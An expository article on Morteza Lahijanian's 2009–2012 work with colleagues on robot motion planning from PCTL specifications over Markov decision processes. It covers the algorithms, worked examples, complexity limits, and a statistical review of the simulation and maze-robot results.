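# Morteza Lahijanian's early work on temporal-logic motion planning with probabilistic guarantees

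## The planning problem and the model of the robot

Motion planning is working out how a robot should move to complete a task. In temporal-logic motion planning, the user writes the task as a logical formula about what must happen and in what order, and an algorithm turns the formula into a control strategy. Between 2009 and 2012 Morteza Lahijanian, then a graduate student in mechanical engineering at Boston University, developed a version of this with Sean Andersson, Calin Belta and others for robots whose actions sometimes fail. The fullest account is *Temporal Logic Motion Planning and Control With Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees* (Lahijanian, Andersson and Belta, 2012), published in IEEE Transactions on Robotics.

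The planning problem starts from a map of regions, each with properties such as being safe or holding medical supplies. The mission is defined in terms of those properties. The task is to find the control strategy with the highest probability of completing the mission, and to compute that probability.

Probabilistic model checking, the general technique behind their solution, is still used on robots. The survey *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025) describes mobile robots in offices and care homes whose control software repeats this kind of analysis as the map changes, and underwater vehicles that use it to plan how to collect data from sensor networks.

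### Missions beyond "go from A to B"

Classical motion planning is the problem of finding a path from A to B that avoids obstacles. By 2012, planners did this well even for robots with complicated dynamics, but the tasks had stayed simple. A user may want the robot to visit A, then B, then C, or to stay out of B until it has visited C or D.

Lahijanian and colleagues illustrate such missions on an indoor map with nine corridors and five intersections. Seven labels describe the regions: Safe, Relatively safe (passable, but better avoided), Unsafe, Medical supply 1, Medical supply 2, Destination 1 and Destination 2. They give four example missions:

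- Reach Destination 1 through Safe regions, using a Relatively safe region only if it has Medical supply 1.
- Reach Destination 1 while avoiding Unsafe regions, and also avoiding any region from which the robot has a 50% or higher chance of ending up somewhere only Relatively safe.
- Reach Destination 1 through regions that are Safe or have Medical supply 2. Then, with probability at least 0.5, reach Destination 2 while avoiding Unsafe regions and any Relatively safe region that lacks Medical supply 1.
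- Visit Destination 1 and then, with probability above 0.9, reach Destination 2 without entering an Unsafe region, in the least total travel time.

In *Motion Planning and Control from Temporal Logic Specifications with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees* (2010), Lahijanian, Wasniewski and colleagues explain why they did not express these missions as costs for the robot to minimise, which is the usual way to pose a decision problem under uncertainty. The standard tools need a cost that is a sum over steps, where each term depends only on the current state and action. A mission that depends on what the robot has already done does not generally fit that form unless the designer enlarges the state to record progress. Even then, the designer has to find a cost function that captures the mission.

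Roboticists already used temporal logic. In *Temporal-Logic-Based Reactive Mission and Motion Planning*, for instance, Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas (2009) generated controllers from a fragment of linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes single infinite runs and can express the requirement that a robot visit a place infinitely often. Their framework guarantees that the robot achieves its task, given a model of the robot and a class of admissible environments. However, most planners of this kind could not represent how likely an action was to succeed.

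*LTL Control in Uncertain Environments with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees* (Ding, Smith and colleagues, 2011) classifies models of the robot by the possible outcomes of an action. In a deterministic model, each action leads to exactly one next region. In a nondeterministic model, an action may lead to any of several regions, with no information about which is more likely. A probabilistic model also gives the probability of each outcome.

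A deterministic planner's route is correct only if every action works, and a robot with noisy motors and sensors will eventually take a wrong turn. A nondeterministic planner looks for a strategy that succeeds whatever happens, which is a stronger guarantee than a probability of success. But if almost any turn can go wrong, such a strategy may not exist, and the planner has no basis for choosing between a route that nearly always works and one that nearly always fails.

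### The Markov decision process

The probabilistic model that Lahijanian and colleagues use is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has these parts:

- a finite set of states, one of which is the initial state;
- a set of actions, some of which are available in each state;
- for each state and available action, a probability distribution over the next state;
- a set of labels for each state, which lists the properties that hold there;
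- a nonnegative cost for each pair of state and action.

"Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the chosen action, not on earlier history. The robot's actions are motion primitives, which are ready-made low-level controllers, such as "turn left", that the planner treats as single actions. Lahijanian and colleagues make each state an ordered pair of map regions, the previous one and the current one. They include the previous region because the direction the robot faces in an intersection depends on the corridor it came from, and this affects where the next action takes it. Each state has the labels of its current region.

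Lahijanian and coauthors take the primitives as given, so the method does not cover their design. An unreliable primitive generally lowers the best probability that the planning algorithm can find, but it does not make the algorithm incorrect.

They illustrate their definitions with a small MDP that has four states, q0 to q3, and four actions, a1 to a4. The initial state q0 is labeled Init, q2 is labeled R2, q3 is labeled R3, and q1 has no label. All costs are zero. Each row below gives the probabilities of the next state for one available action.

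| State and action | to q0 | to q1 | to q2 | to q3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q0, a1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| q1, a2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| q1, a3 | 0 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| q1, a4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| q2, a1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| q2, a4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| q3, a1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| q3, a4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The only real choice of action is at q1. Action a3 always moves the system to q2 or q3. Action a2 has a 10% chance of leaving it at q1, and a4 usually sends it back to the initial state.

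A policy is a rule that chooses the next action based on the states visited so far. It is stationary if its choice depends only on the current state. Once a policy fixes the actions, the probability of a finite path is the product of the transition probabilities along it. Suppose the policy chooses a1 at q0, a2 at q1, a4 at q2 and a1 at q3. The path q0, q1, q2 then has probability 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. Formally, this is the probability of the set of all infinite runs that begin with those three states. This connects the probabilities of finite paths to statements about whole runs.

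The probability of completing a mission, called the satisfaction probability, is the total probability of the runs that complete it. For the mission "reach R2 without passing through R3" under the same policy, the system may go straight from q1 to q2, or stay at q1 once first, or twice, and so on. The probabilities of these runs are 0.5, 0.05, 0.005, and so on, which add up to 5/9, or about 0.556.

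No policy is sure to complete the same mission, so a planner that requires certainty would find no solution. Only a2 and a3 lead from q1 to q2, and both can also lead to q3. Some policies are still clearly better than others, since one that always chooses a4 at q1 never reaches q2.

### Writing the mission in PCTL

The user writes missions in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). *A logic for reasoning about time and reliability* (Hansson and Jonsson, 1994) introduced PCTL for statements such as "after a request, there is at least a 98% probability of service within 2 seconds". Its state formulas are true or false in a state, and its path formulas are true or false of a run. Labels are the simplest state formulas, and the user can combine state formulas with "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "or" (∨). The other operators are as follows, where φ is a state formula and ψ is a path formula.

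| Operator | Notation | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Next | X φ | φ holds in the next state |
| Bounded until | φ1 U≤k φ2 | φ2 holds within k steps, and φ1 holds at every step before that |
| Until | φ1 U φ2 | φ2 holds at some step, and φ1 holds at every step before that |
| Eventually | ♦ φ | φ holds at some step (short for "true U φ") |
| Probability | P≥p [ψ] | the probability that a run satisfies ψ is at least p |
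| Expected cost | E≤c [φ] | the expected total cost of reaching a state where φ holds is at most c |

The last two also allow the other comparisons (<, ≤, > and ≥). "Always φ" needs no separate algorithm, because its probability under a policy is one minus the probability that φ eventually fails.

Hansson and Jonsson defined the logic for Markov chains, which involve no choice of actions. In an MDP, the probability of satisfying a formula depends on the policy, so a requirement such as "at least 0.9" needs a convention about which policies must meet it. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2021), in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, distinguish verification, which means checking whether the requirement holds under every policy, from synthesis, which means finding one policy under which it holds. Lahijanian and colleagues work on synthesis. In their definition, a state satisfies P≥0.9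 [ψ] if some policy starting from that state satisfies ψ with probability at least 0.9. Usually they look for a policy that maximizes this probability, and write the query as Pmax=? [ψ].

With S for Safe, R for Relatively safe, M1 for Medical supply 1 and D1 for Destination 1, the first example mission becomes

Pmax=? [ (S ∨ (R ∧ M1)) U D1 ].

In words, the problem is to find the policy that maximises the probability of reaching Destination 1 such that every region before it is either Safe, or Relatively safe with Medical supply 1. Under the formula, the starting region must also meet this condition, unless it is itself Destination 1. The destination does not have to be safe, and nothing that happens after the robot arrives matters.

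The second mission needs a nested formula, in which one probability requirement sits inside another:

Pmax=? [ (P<0.50 [X R] ∧ ¬Unsafe) U D1 ].

The English specification concerns the probability of "converging" to a Relatively safe region, but the formula is narrower because it uses "next", which covers only one step. A region from which the robot would probably reach a Relatively safe one in two steps could still satisfy the formula. A user who wants to exclude such regions has to write a different formula.

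### Where the uncertainty enters

Noise can make a robot go to the wrong place or leave it unable to determine its location. Lahijanian and colleagues model the first effect but assume that the robot can always determine its location.

Suppose the robot is in an intersection and the policy chooses "turn right". Its motors are imprecise, and the controller steers by noisy readings from a laser scanner. In one simulated run, the readings did not properly pick out the corridor on the right, and the robot failed to make the turn. In the MDP, this failure is one possible outcome of "turn right" in that state. The transition table includes its probability, so planning does not require identifying whether a motor or a sensor caused the error.

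The model also assumes that the robot can always determine exactly which region it is in. The policy depends on this because it chooses each action based on the regions visited so far. If the robot mistook one intersection for another, it would carry out the action meant for the other, and the transition table has no entry for that mistake. The computed probability therefore accounts for sensing errors that change where an action takes the robot, but not for errors in identifying its current region. In *Synthesis for Robots*, Kress-Gazit, Lahijanian and Raman (2018) make the general point that such guarantees hold at the model's level of abstraction, and that a real robot can still fail.

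In 2010 Lahijanian and colleagues called the assumption "restrictive" in one passage and "not overly restrictive" for indoor navigation in another. Both descriptions seem fair, because regions can be marked with electronic tags in a building, but this may be impractical elsewhere. Without the assumption, the robot's motion would have to be modeled as a partially observable MDP (POMDP), and the authors regarded planning for POMDPs from temporal-logic formulas as an unsolved problem.

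### From one chosen run to all successful runs

The assumption about location was already present in the group's first paper on the subject. In December 2009 Lahijanian, Andersson and Belta, in *A Probabilistic Approach for Control of a Stochastic System from LTL Specifications*, considered a more abstract system, whose state x changes according to a linear equation with random noise:

dx = (Ax + Bu) dt + dw, y = Cx + v.

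Here u is the control input, y is the measurement, w and v are noise, and A, B and C are fixed matrices. The exact state x is uncertain, but the authors assumed that the controller can identify the region that contains it.

In their example, ten linear inequalities divided a two-dimensional state space into 33 regions. The authors designed 55 control symbols, each combining control laws with stopping conditions. There was one symbol for each of the 54 borders between neighbouring regions, and one to keep the system where it was. To estimate the transition probabilities, they simulated 2,000 particles for each combination of region and symbol, or about 3.6 million particles, which took around 21 hours.

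The mission was to visit three targets in order and avoid three obstacles. The method first ignored the noise and used existing tools to find one sequence of regions that satisfied the LTL formula. It then tried to maximize the probability of following that sequence. At each step the controller chose the symbol most likely to lead to the next region in the sequence. If the system stayed where it was, the controller tried again, but if it moved to a wrong region, the run counted as a failure.

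This is conservative, as the authors acknowledge, because the system can leave the chosen sequence without violating the mission. In their example, the second target consisted of three regions, q20, q21 and q29, and the sequence for one starting point went through q29. A system that drifted into q20 instead would still have reached the second target and might well have gone on to the third, but the method would have stopped and recorded a failure. The probability of following the sequence is therefore only a lower bound on the probability of completing the mission. The sequence may also be a poor choice, since the method picks it without regard to noise and a longer route might be safer.

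The step-by-step rule has a further weakness, which the authors do not discuss. Suppose the robot reaches the next region with probability 0.5 and stays put with probability 0.4 under one symbol, while under another it reaches the region with probability 0.6 and otherwise strays. The rule picks the second symbol because it is more likely to succeed in one step, but the robot can retry the first whenever it stays put, and so eventually succeeds about 83% of the time.

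In 2010 Lahijanian and colleagues maximised the probability of satisfying the formula by any run, rather than fixing one run in advance as they had before. They handled PCTL formulas with a single "until" and tested the method on a real robot. *Control of Markov Decision Processes from PCTL specifications* (Lahijanian, Andersson and Belta, 2011) added "next", "bounded until" and nested formulas, and the 2012 article added expected costs and Boolean combinations of probability requirements.

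## How the best policy is computed and what is proved about it

Lahijanian and colleagues compute a policy by splitting the formula into its operators and solving them one at a time, from the innermost outwards. They adapted the algorithm for each operator from probabilistic model checking. For a formula with a single probability requirement, the method finds the best policy. With several requirements it stays fast, but it can fail to find a policy when one exists, or return one that is not the best.

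### A single "until"

The mission "reach R2 without passing through R3" is written Pmax=? [¬R3 U R2]. To solve it on the four-state MDP, the algorithm first sorts the states. It assigns probability 1 to q2, where the mission has already succeeded, and 0 to q3, where it has failed. The states q0 and q1 are undecided.

Let x0 and x1 be the best probabilities from q0 and q1. The best probability from a state is at least what any one action there can give, so each action yields a constraint:

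- a1 at q0: x0 ≥ x1
- a2 at q1: x1 ≥ 0.1x1 + 0.5
- a3 at q1: x1 ≥ 0.56
- a4 at q1: x1 ≥ 0.8x0 + 0.2x1

The algorithm solves a linear program to find the smallest x0 + x1 that satisfies all the constraints. The constraint for a2 simplifies to x1 ≥ 0.5/0.9, or about 0.556, which is the value of repeating a2 until the system leaves q1. The constraint for a3 gives a slightly higher bound, and the one for a4 simplifies to x1 ≥ x0. The solution is therefore x0 = x1 = 0.56, with a3 as the best action at q1.

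Minimising gives the maximum probability because the constraints set only lower limits, and only the smallest solution that satisfies them is achievable. For instance, x0 = x1 = 0.9 satisfies all four constraints, but no policy succeeds that often.

Reading the policy off the solution takes care, because a4 can lead from q1 back to q0. The 2012 article says only that the actions that produce the optimal values can be identified. At q1, both a3 and a4 meet their constraints with equality; for a4, 0.8 × 0.56 + 0.2 × 0.56 = 0.56. A policy that always chose a4 there would move between q0 and q1 forever and never reach R2. A policy that chooses a4 attains the optimal value only if it eventually chooses a3, so the algorithm has to break ties in favour of actions that make progress toward R2.

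In *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, a standard tutorial on model checking, Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues warn that this step needs more care for maximum probabilities than for minimum ones. One of their solutions uses value iteration, which starts the undecided states at probability 0 and improves the estimates in rounds. This solution changes a state's action only when the new one is strictly better. Here the first round picks a3 at q1. Action a4 later ties with a3 but never beats it, so a3 stays.

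Value iteration can also solve much larger models than linear programming can. In the tutorial's benchmarks, one variant solved a model with 1.87 million states in 14.4 seconds. However, its results are approximate, and the usual stopping rule, which ends the computation when the estimates change by less than a set threshold, does not bound the remaining error. In one small example with a threshold of 0.001, the estimates stopped about 0.0015 short of the true value. Lahijanian and colleagues mention both methods as options.

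### Deadlines, single steps and costs

With "bounded until", the best action can depend on how much time is left. Suppose the system is in q1 and has two steps to reach R3.

| First action at q1 | Second action, if still at q1 | Probability of reaching R3 in time |
|---|---|---|
| a3 | (a3 always leaves q1) | 0.44 |
| a2 | a2 | 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.44 |
| a2 | a3 | 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.44 = 0.444 |

With one step left, a3 is best because it is more likely to reach R3. With two steps left, a2 is better because it has a 10% chance of staying at q1, which leaves time for another try. No stationary policy can do both, so the algorithm works backwards from the deadline and stores a best action for each state and number of remaining steps.

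The "next" operator needs only one step of this calculation. For each action, the algorithm adds up the probabilities of moving to a state where the required property holds. It can then pick the best action or keep every action that meets a given bound. For example, P≥0.6 [X ¬R3] requires a probability of at least 0.6 of avoiding R3 in the next step. At q1, this leaves a2 and a4 available, with probabilities of 0.6 and 1, and excludes a3, with 0.56.

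The minimum expected cost is also computed with a linear program, but the algorithm must first set aside the states where that minimum is infinite. According to Forejt and colleagues, the minimum is infinite only if the probability of reaching the target is below 1 under every policy. Lahijanian and colleagues wrongly define these states as the ones where the probability is below 1 "for some policies", which is the test for an infinite maximum cost.

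The four-state MDP shows the difference when every action costs 1 and the target is R2. A policy that always chooses a4 at q1 never arrives, so the printed definition makes the cost from q0 infinite. But a policy that chooses a3 at q1, and a4 to return from q3, arrives with probability 1 at an expected cost of about 3.57. The definition may just be misworded, since the article proposes to find the infinite-cost states by checking the formula P<1 [♦ φ], for which a standard model checker would return the correct set. The tutorial adds that loops with zero cost need separate treatment, since a policy could otherwise stay in them forever without adding cost or reaching the target.

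### Nested formulas

For a mission of the form Pmax=? [φL U φR], where φL or φR contains its own probability requirement, the method has five steps:

1. Find the states where φR holds, and a policy that meets its requirement from those states.
2. Find the states where φL holds, and the actions that satisfy it. If φL uses "next", keep all such actions. If it uses "until" or "bounded until", keep only the one action per state that the algorithm for that operator selects.
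3. Delete all other actions from the φL states. If a state has no actions left, add one that stays put.
4. Solve the outer formula on the reduced MDP.
5. Follow the resulting policy until the system reaches a φR state, then switch to the policy from step 1.

The inner requirements must have numerical bounds, such as "at least 0.5", because the algorithm must compute which states satisfy them. The switch in step 5 is necessary because the outer policy brings the robot to a place from which the second stage is possible but does not carry out that stage.

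In 2011, Lahijanian and colleagues solved Pmax=? [P≤0.50 [X R2] U≤2 R3] on the four-state MDP as an example. The goal is to maximize the probability of reaching R3 within two steps while passing only through states where the chance of moving to R2 next is at most 0.5. Action a3 breaks this condition at q1 because it leads to R2 with probability 0.56, and a1 breaks it at q2 because it stays in R2 with certainty. The algorithm deletes both actions and solves the bounded until on what remains. From q0, the first step always leads to q1, with one step left. The best remaining action there is a2, which reaches R3 with probability 0.40, compared with 0.44 for a3 if the condition were dropped.

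For a two-stage mission, the algorithm returns the probability of reaching a φR state, not of completing both stages. Lahijanian and colleagues give bounds on the probability of completing both. For example, if the robot reaches a φR state with probability p, and its chance of completing the second stage from those states ranges from 0.5 to 0.8, then its chance of completing both lies between 0.5p and 0.8p. Their six-state example has only one φR state, so the bounds coincide and the probability is 0.0574 × 0.42, or about 0.024.

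They give bounds because they do not know which φR state the robot will reach first. However, once the policy is fixed, the MDP becomes a Markov chain, and one can calculate the probability of reaching each φR state first. Weighting the second-stage probabilities by these probabilities would give an exact result.

The larger limitation is that the policy maximises only the chance of arrival at each stage. Suppose one entrance to Destination 1 can be reached with probability 0.9 and gives a 0.5 chance of completing the second stage, while another has probabilities of 0.8 and 0.95. The algorithm chooses the first entrance, so the probability of completing both stages is 0.45, although the other would give 0.76.

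### Missed solutions

Lahijanian and colleagues describe their method as sound, meaning it returns only correct policies, but incomplete for some formulas, meaning it can fail to find a policy when one exists. It is incomplete because step 2 may keep only one action in each state, even when others would also satisfy φL. Keeping all satisfying policies would require listing every satisfying path, and the number of paths grows exponentially.

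The paper gives a counterexample in which the algorithm misses the best policy, using the formula Pmax=? [P≥0.5 [♦≤2 D1] U D2]. The robot must reach D2, passing only through states from which it has at least a 0.5 chance of reaching D1 within two steps. In the initial state, actions a1 and a2 both meet this condition. The algorithm keeps a2 and deletes a1, but only a1 can lead to D2. It therefore returns 0, although a policy that uses a1 succeeds with probability 0.5.

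The same thing happens when "and" joins two probability requirements. The algorithm finds one policy for each, and reports no solution if they choose different actions in a state where both requirements hold. On the four-state MDP, consider

P≥0.5 [¬R3 U R2] ∧ P≥0.4 [¬R2 U R3].

At q1, action a3 is best for the left-hand requirement, with a probability of 0.56 against 0.556 for repeating a2. Action a2 is best for the right-hand requirement, with 0.444 against 0.44. Because these choices differ, the algorithm finds no solution, even though either action, used consistently, satisfies both requirements.

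Lahijanian and his co-authors claim completeness for nested formulas whose left-hand side contains no "until" or "bounded until" requirement. Such formulas can express many practical missions, such as "reach A and then B while always avoiding C", or "reach A through regions where the chance of entering C at the next step is below 0.3". The three example missions on the indoor map that maximise a probability all have this form.

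Even here, the claim depends on considering only policies that pick a definite action each time. In one line of the 2011 example, the inner bound is 0.55 instead of 0.50. The algorithm still deletes a3 under this bound. But a policy that chose randomly at q1, taking a3 with probability 5/6 and a2 with probability 1/6, would satisfy the side condition by moving to R2 with probability exactly 0.55. It would move to R3 with probability 0.433, which is higher than the algorithm's 0.40.

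### "Some policy" or "every policy"

Lahijanian and colleagues count a requirement as true if some policy satisfies it, so P≥0.5 [¬R3 U R2] is true at q1, because a3 gives 0.56. The standard reading, set out by Forejt and colleagues, requires every policy to satisfy it, which makes the same formula false because always choosing a4 gives 0. A user of a standard model checker can express "some policy achieves at least 0.5" by negation, as "it is not the case that every policy gives less than 0.5". This works for simple formulas, but the tool may give a different answer for a nested mission copied into it unchanged.

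The "some policy" reading also leaves unclear whether one policy must meet all the requirements or each requirement may have its own, although a robot can follow only one policy. Deleting actions in step 3 makes the outer policy satisfy φL, but the switch in step 5 can undo this.

The claim of soundness does not hold for every nested formula if a single policy has to satisfy all of it. For example, suppose state s always leads to state t, where one action leads to D1 and another to D2, and the system stays in whichever it reaches. The mission is to reach t from s. The side condition at s is a 0.9 chance of reaching D1 within two steps, and the requirement at t is a 0.9 chance of reaching D2 next. Each is achievable separately, so the algorithm reports probability 1. But no policy can meet both, and the algorithm's policy fails the side condition at s because it switches on arrival at t and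 takes the action to D2. This conflict cannot arise when the side condition concerns only the labels of the next state, as in the second indoor mission.

### The difficulty of full PCTL synthesis

The method's running time is linear in the number of probability and cost operators in the formula and polynomial in the size of the MDP, measured as the total number of actions available across all states. The "until" and expected cost operators take the most computation because each requires solving a linear program.

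Finding a single policy that satisfies an arbitrary PCTL formula is much harder. Baier, Größer and colleagues (2004) showed in *Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* that the problem is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it unless P = NP. For stationary deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state, it is NP-complete. A computer can check each such policy quickly, but the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states.

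There are infinitely many stationary policies if a policy may choose actions at random. Kučera and Stražovský's *On the Controller Synthesis for Finite-State Markov Decision Processes* handles this by expressing "a suitable policy exists" as a statement about real numbers, with the action probabilities as unknowns. Existing algorithms can decide such statements in exponential time. Their result also covers systems in which an opponent controls some of the states.

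No algorithm can decide in general whether a suitable policy exists when policies may use the whole history. Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues proved this in *Stochastic Games with Branching-Time Winning Objectives* (2006) by building MDPs that simulate a simple computer with two counters. The policy encodes a counter's value in how often it repeats a choice, and a requirement that some probability be exactly 5/8 ensures that successive values are consistent. PCTL can express this requirement as "at least 5/8 and at most 5/8". A suitable policy then exists only if the computer can return to its first instruction infinitely often, which is undecidable in general. The problem remains undecidable if the policy may use only finite memory.

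These results do not contradict the polynomial running time of Lahijanian and colleagues' algorithm, because the algorithm may fail to find a policy even when one exists.

Some of the lost solutions can be recovered efficiently. If policies may use memory and random choices, linear programming takes polynomial time to find one that reaches each of several targets with its required probability, whenever such a policy exists. *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (Ohlmann, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2025) reviews this and other known results. Its review lists the history-dependent case of full PCTL as unknown, although its introduction calls it undecidable. The proof by Brázdil and colleagues uses only operators that PCTL can express, so "undecidable" appears to be right.

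Ohlmann and colleagues also present a new algorithm for some nested safety formulas. They use an example to show why solving the inner requirement first can fail. With probability at least 7/12, the robot should stay in states from which it has at least a 7/12 chance of always avoiding a hazard. The policy that is best at avoiding the hazard meets the outer requirement with probability only 1/2, which is too low. A policy that takes more risk in some states meets it with probability 2/3.

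Their algorithm therefore stores, for each state, the combinations of probabilities that a single policy can achieve for all parts of the formula together, rather than committing to one best action for the inner requirement. It extends these sets round by round. The resulting policies may use memory and random choices. The authors prove that the algorithm is sound and that it finds a policy whenever some policy could satisfy the formula with slightly stricter bounds. As printed, the algorithm has no stopping rule for formulas that no policy can satisfy.

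The algorithm cannot replace the earlier method for robot missions, because its formulas exclude "next" and the ordinary "until". They use a weaker "until" that is also satisfied if the robot respects the safety condition forever but never arrives. A user could require the robot to stay out of danger on the way to Destination 1, but could not require it to get there.

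## What the simulations and robot trials showed

Lahijanian and colleagues tested the method in the Robotic InDoor Environment (RIDE), a maze they built at Boston University, and in a matching simulator. The simulated success rates were within 0.034 of the predicted probabilities. The robot's success rates were also close to the predictions, but it attempted only two missions, 35 times each, too few to show more than rough agreement.

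### The maze and the robot

The walls of RIDE are interlocking pieces of polystyrene foam, so the researchers could easily change the layout. The robot, a small wheeled iRobot Create, carries a laptop, a laser scanner and a reader for radio-frequency identification (RFID) tags. A line of tags marks each boundary between a corridor and an intersection, and the robot reads them to identify the region it is entering. Lahijanian and colleagues used the tags to meet the assumption that the robot always knows which region it is in.

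The robot has four motion primitives: FollowRoad, GoLeft, GoRight and GoStraight. Each takes two laser readings at set angles to the robot's heading, finds the point midway between them and steers toward it. The angles are different for each primitive. All four slow the robot down near obstacles and include emergency maneuvers.

Only FollowRoad is available in corridors. At a four-way intersection the policy chooses among the other three primitives, and at a three-way intersection it chooses between GoLeft and GoRight.

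### Building the model

Each state of the MDP pairs the robot's previous region with its current one. For example, if the robot enters intersection I2 from corridor C1, GoLeft should take it to C4, GoRight to C3 and GoStraight to C6.

Each opening between a corridor and an intersection gives two states, one for each direction of travel. The small maze, which the team built, has two four-way and three three-way intersections, giving 17 openings and 34 states. The large maze, which they used only in the simulator, has two four-way and six three-way intersections, giving 26 openings and 52 states.

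Estimating all the transition probabilities on the real robot would have taken too long, so the team used the simulator, which imitates the response times, control errors and laser noise they had measured on the robot. They ran 500 simulations for each primitive available in each state. In each run, the simulated robot started at the beginning of the state's first region, drove into the second and applied the primitive. The fraction of runs that ended in each neighboring region became the probability of that transition.

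The small maze has 59 combinations of state and primitive, and the large one has 86. At 500 runs per combination, the model of the small maze required 29,500 simulations and the model of the large one required 43,000.

To check the small model, the researchers picked four of its 59 transition distributions at random and measured them on the robot. They found no significant difference from the simulator in any of the four.

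### The missions and their results

The 2012 article has five test missions, numbered from 5 because the first four are only illustrations. Specifications 5 and 6 are for the small maze, and the rest are for the large one.

- **Specification 5:** Reach Destination 1 through regions that are Safe, or that are Relatively safe and have a medical supply of either type.
- **Specification 6:** Reach Destination 1 through Safe or Relatively safe regions.
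- **Specification 7:** The second example mission, now in the large maze: reach Destination 1 while avoiding Unsafe regions and those with a 50% or higher chance of leading straight to a Relatively safe one.
- **Specification 8:** Reach Destination 1 while avoiding Unsafe regions and any Relatively safe region that lacks Medical supply 1. Then, with probability at least 0.5, reach Destination 2 through regions that are Safe or have Medical supply 2.
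- **Specification 9:** Reach Destination 1 and then, with probability 1, a region that has both medical supplies, at the lowest expected cost.

The table also includes an easier mission that Lahijanian and colleagues tried in their 2011 paper, reaching Destination 1 in the large maze while avoiding Unsafe regions. The simulated figures come from 500 runs of each policy, and the robot figures from 35.

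| Mission | Predicted | Simulated | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification 5 | 0.227 | 0.260 | 0.229 |
| Specification 6 | 0.674 | 0.642 | 0.629 |
| Avoid Unsafe regions | 0.862 | 0.838 | not run |
| Specification 7 | 0.152 | 0.118 | not run |
| Specification 8, first destination | 0.456 | 0.435 | not run |
| Specification 8, both destinations | 0.259 | 0.244 | not run |
| Specification 9, expected cost | 5.43 | 5.27 | not run |

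Even the best possible policy for Specification 7 fails in about 85% of attempts. Much of this is due to the mission rather than the robot. In the same maze, with the same primitives, the robot can reach Destination 1 with probability 0.862 if it only has to avoid Unsafe regions. The extra condition in Specification 7 lowers this to 0.152. Similarly, the best probability in the small maze falls from 0.674 to 0.227 when the robot may enter Relatively safe regions only if they have medical supplies.

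The risk of failure also grows with each intersection on a route. In a film of the robot carrying out Specification 6, it crosses four intersections on its way to the destination. If each crossing went as planned 90% of the time, and any mistake ended the mission, the robot would succeed about 66% of the time.

Specification 8 requires a probability of at least 0.5 only for the second stage, once the robot is at Destination 1. Dividing the probability of reaching both destinations (0.259) by the probability of reaching Destination 1 (0.456) gives about 0.57 for that stage, so the mission's requirement is met. The researchers could calculate an exact probability for both stages, rather than a range, because the robot can reach Destination 1 from only one direction.

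The costs in Specification 9 are 0 for FollowRoad, 1 for GoRight, 2 for GoStraight and 3 for GoLeft. The mission does not restrict the route, so a wrong turn adds cost but does not cause failure. The formula minimizes the expected cost of reaching Destination 1, provided that the robot can then reach the medical supplies with certainty. It covers less than the English description because it leaves out the cost of that second trip.

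### Predictions against simulations

The predictions and the simulated results both depend on the same simulator, so comparing them tests how well the MDP describes that simulator but not whether the simulator is an accurate model of the robot.

Lahijanian and colleagues reasonably call the differences small, but they do not test whether chance could explain them. Their figures allow a rough check. If a policy's true success probability is p, its success rate over 500 runs has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/500). For Specification 7 this is 0.016, so the simulated rate is about 2.1 standard errors below the prediction. The gaps for the other missions are between 0.8 and 1.8 standard errors.

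On its own, the result for Specification 7 is weak evidence of a problem. Chance would produce a gap that large in about 3% of single comparisons, but five missions have a success rate (counting only the first destination for Specification 8), and the chance of at least one such gap among five is about 16%.

The five gaps together are harder to attribute to chance. The squares of the gaps, measured in standard errors, add up to about 13.2. If the predictions were exactly right, chance would produce a total at least that high only about 2% of the time.

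For Specification 9 no such check is possible, because the researchers give the average cost but not how much it varied between runs.

Lahijanian and colleagues suggest that the differences are "likely because of remaining non-Markovian behavior", meaning that the result of an action may depend on more than the current pair of regions. For instance, a robot that has just made a bad turn may enter the next corridor at an unusual angle, which may affect what happens next. In 2010 they had concluded from extensive trials that pairs of regions were enough to make the model Markovian. They did not test directly whether earlier regions still mattered, for example by comparing runs that reached the same state by different routes.

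Sampling error in the transition probabilities is another possible cause, which they do not mention. Each probability was estimated from 500 runs, and the errors carry over into the prediction. If a mission had four turns in a row, each with a true success probability of 0.9, the predicted probability of completing all four would have a standard error of about 0.020. This is nearly as large as the 0.021 standard error of the success rate in 500 simulated missions.

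If the errors in the predictions were as large as those in the simulated rates, chance would produce gaps like the observed ones about a quarter of the time, and non-Markovian behavior would not be needed to explain them. One way to account for these errors is to use interval MDPs, which give each transition probability a range instead of a single value.

Choosing the best policy can also make the predictions too optimistic, because the algorithm tends to select actions whose probabilities were overestimated. The results only partly fit this explanation. Simulated success was lower than predicted for four of the five missions, but it was higher for Specification 5, and the simulated cost for Specification 9 was better than predicted.

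### What 35 robot runs can show

The robot's success rates correspond to 8 successes in 35 runs for Specification 5 and 22 in 35 for Specification 6. The papers give no confidence intervals for these rates, but the intervals are easy to calculate from the counts. For 40 trials or fewer, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) recommend the Wilson interval, among others, in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*. They show that the usual textbook formula can be unreliable. For example, with 40 trials and a true probability of 0.5, its "95%" interval contains the true value only 91.9% of the time.

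The 95% Wilson intervals for the robot's true success rate are about 0.12 to 0.39 on Specification 5 and 0.46 to 0.77 on Specification 6. Each interval contains the corresponding predicted and simulated values, but both intervals are wide.

Lahijanian and colleagues make the stronger claim that the robot's results matched the simulator's "with a minimum certainty of 0.95", based on chi-square and Fisher exact tests. They describe their check of the four transition distributions in similar terms.

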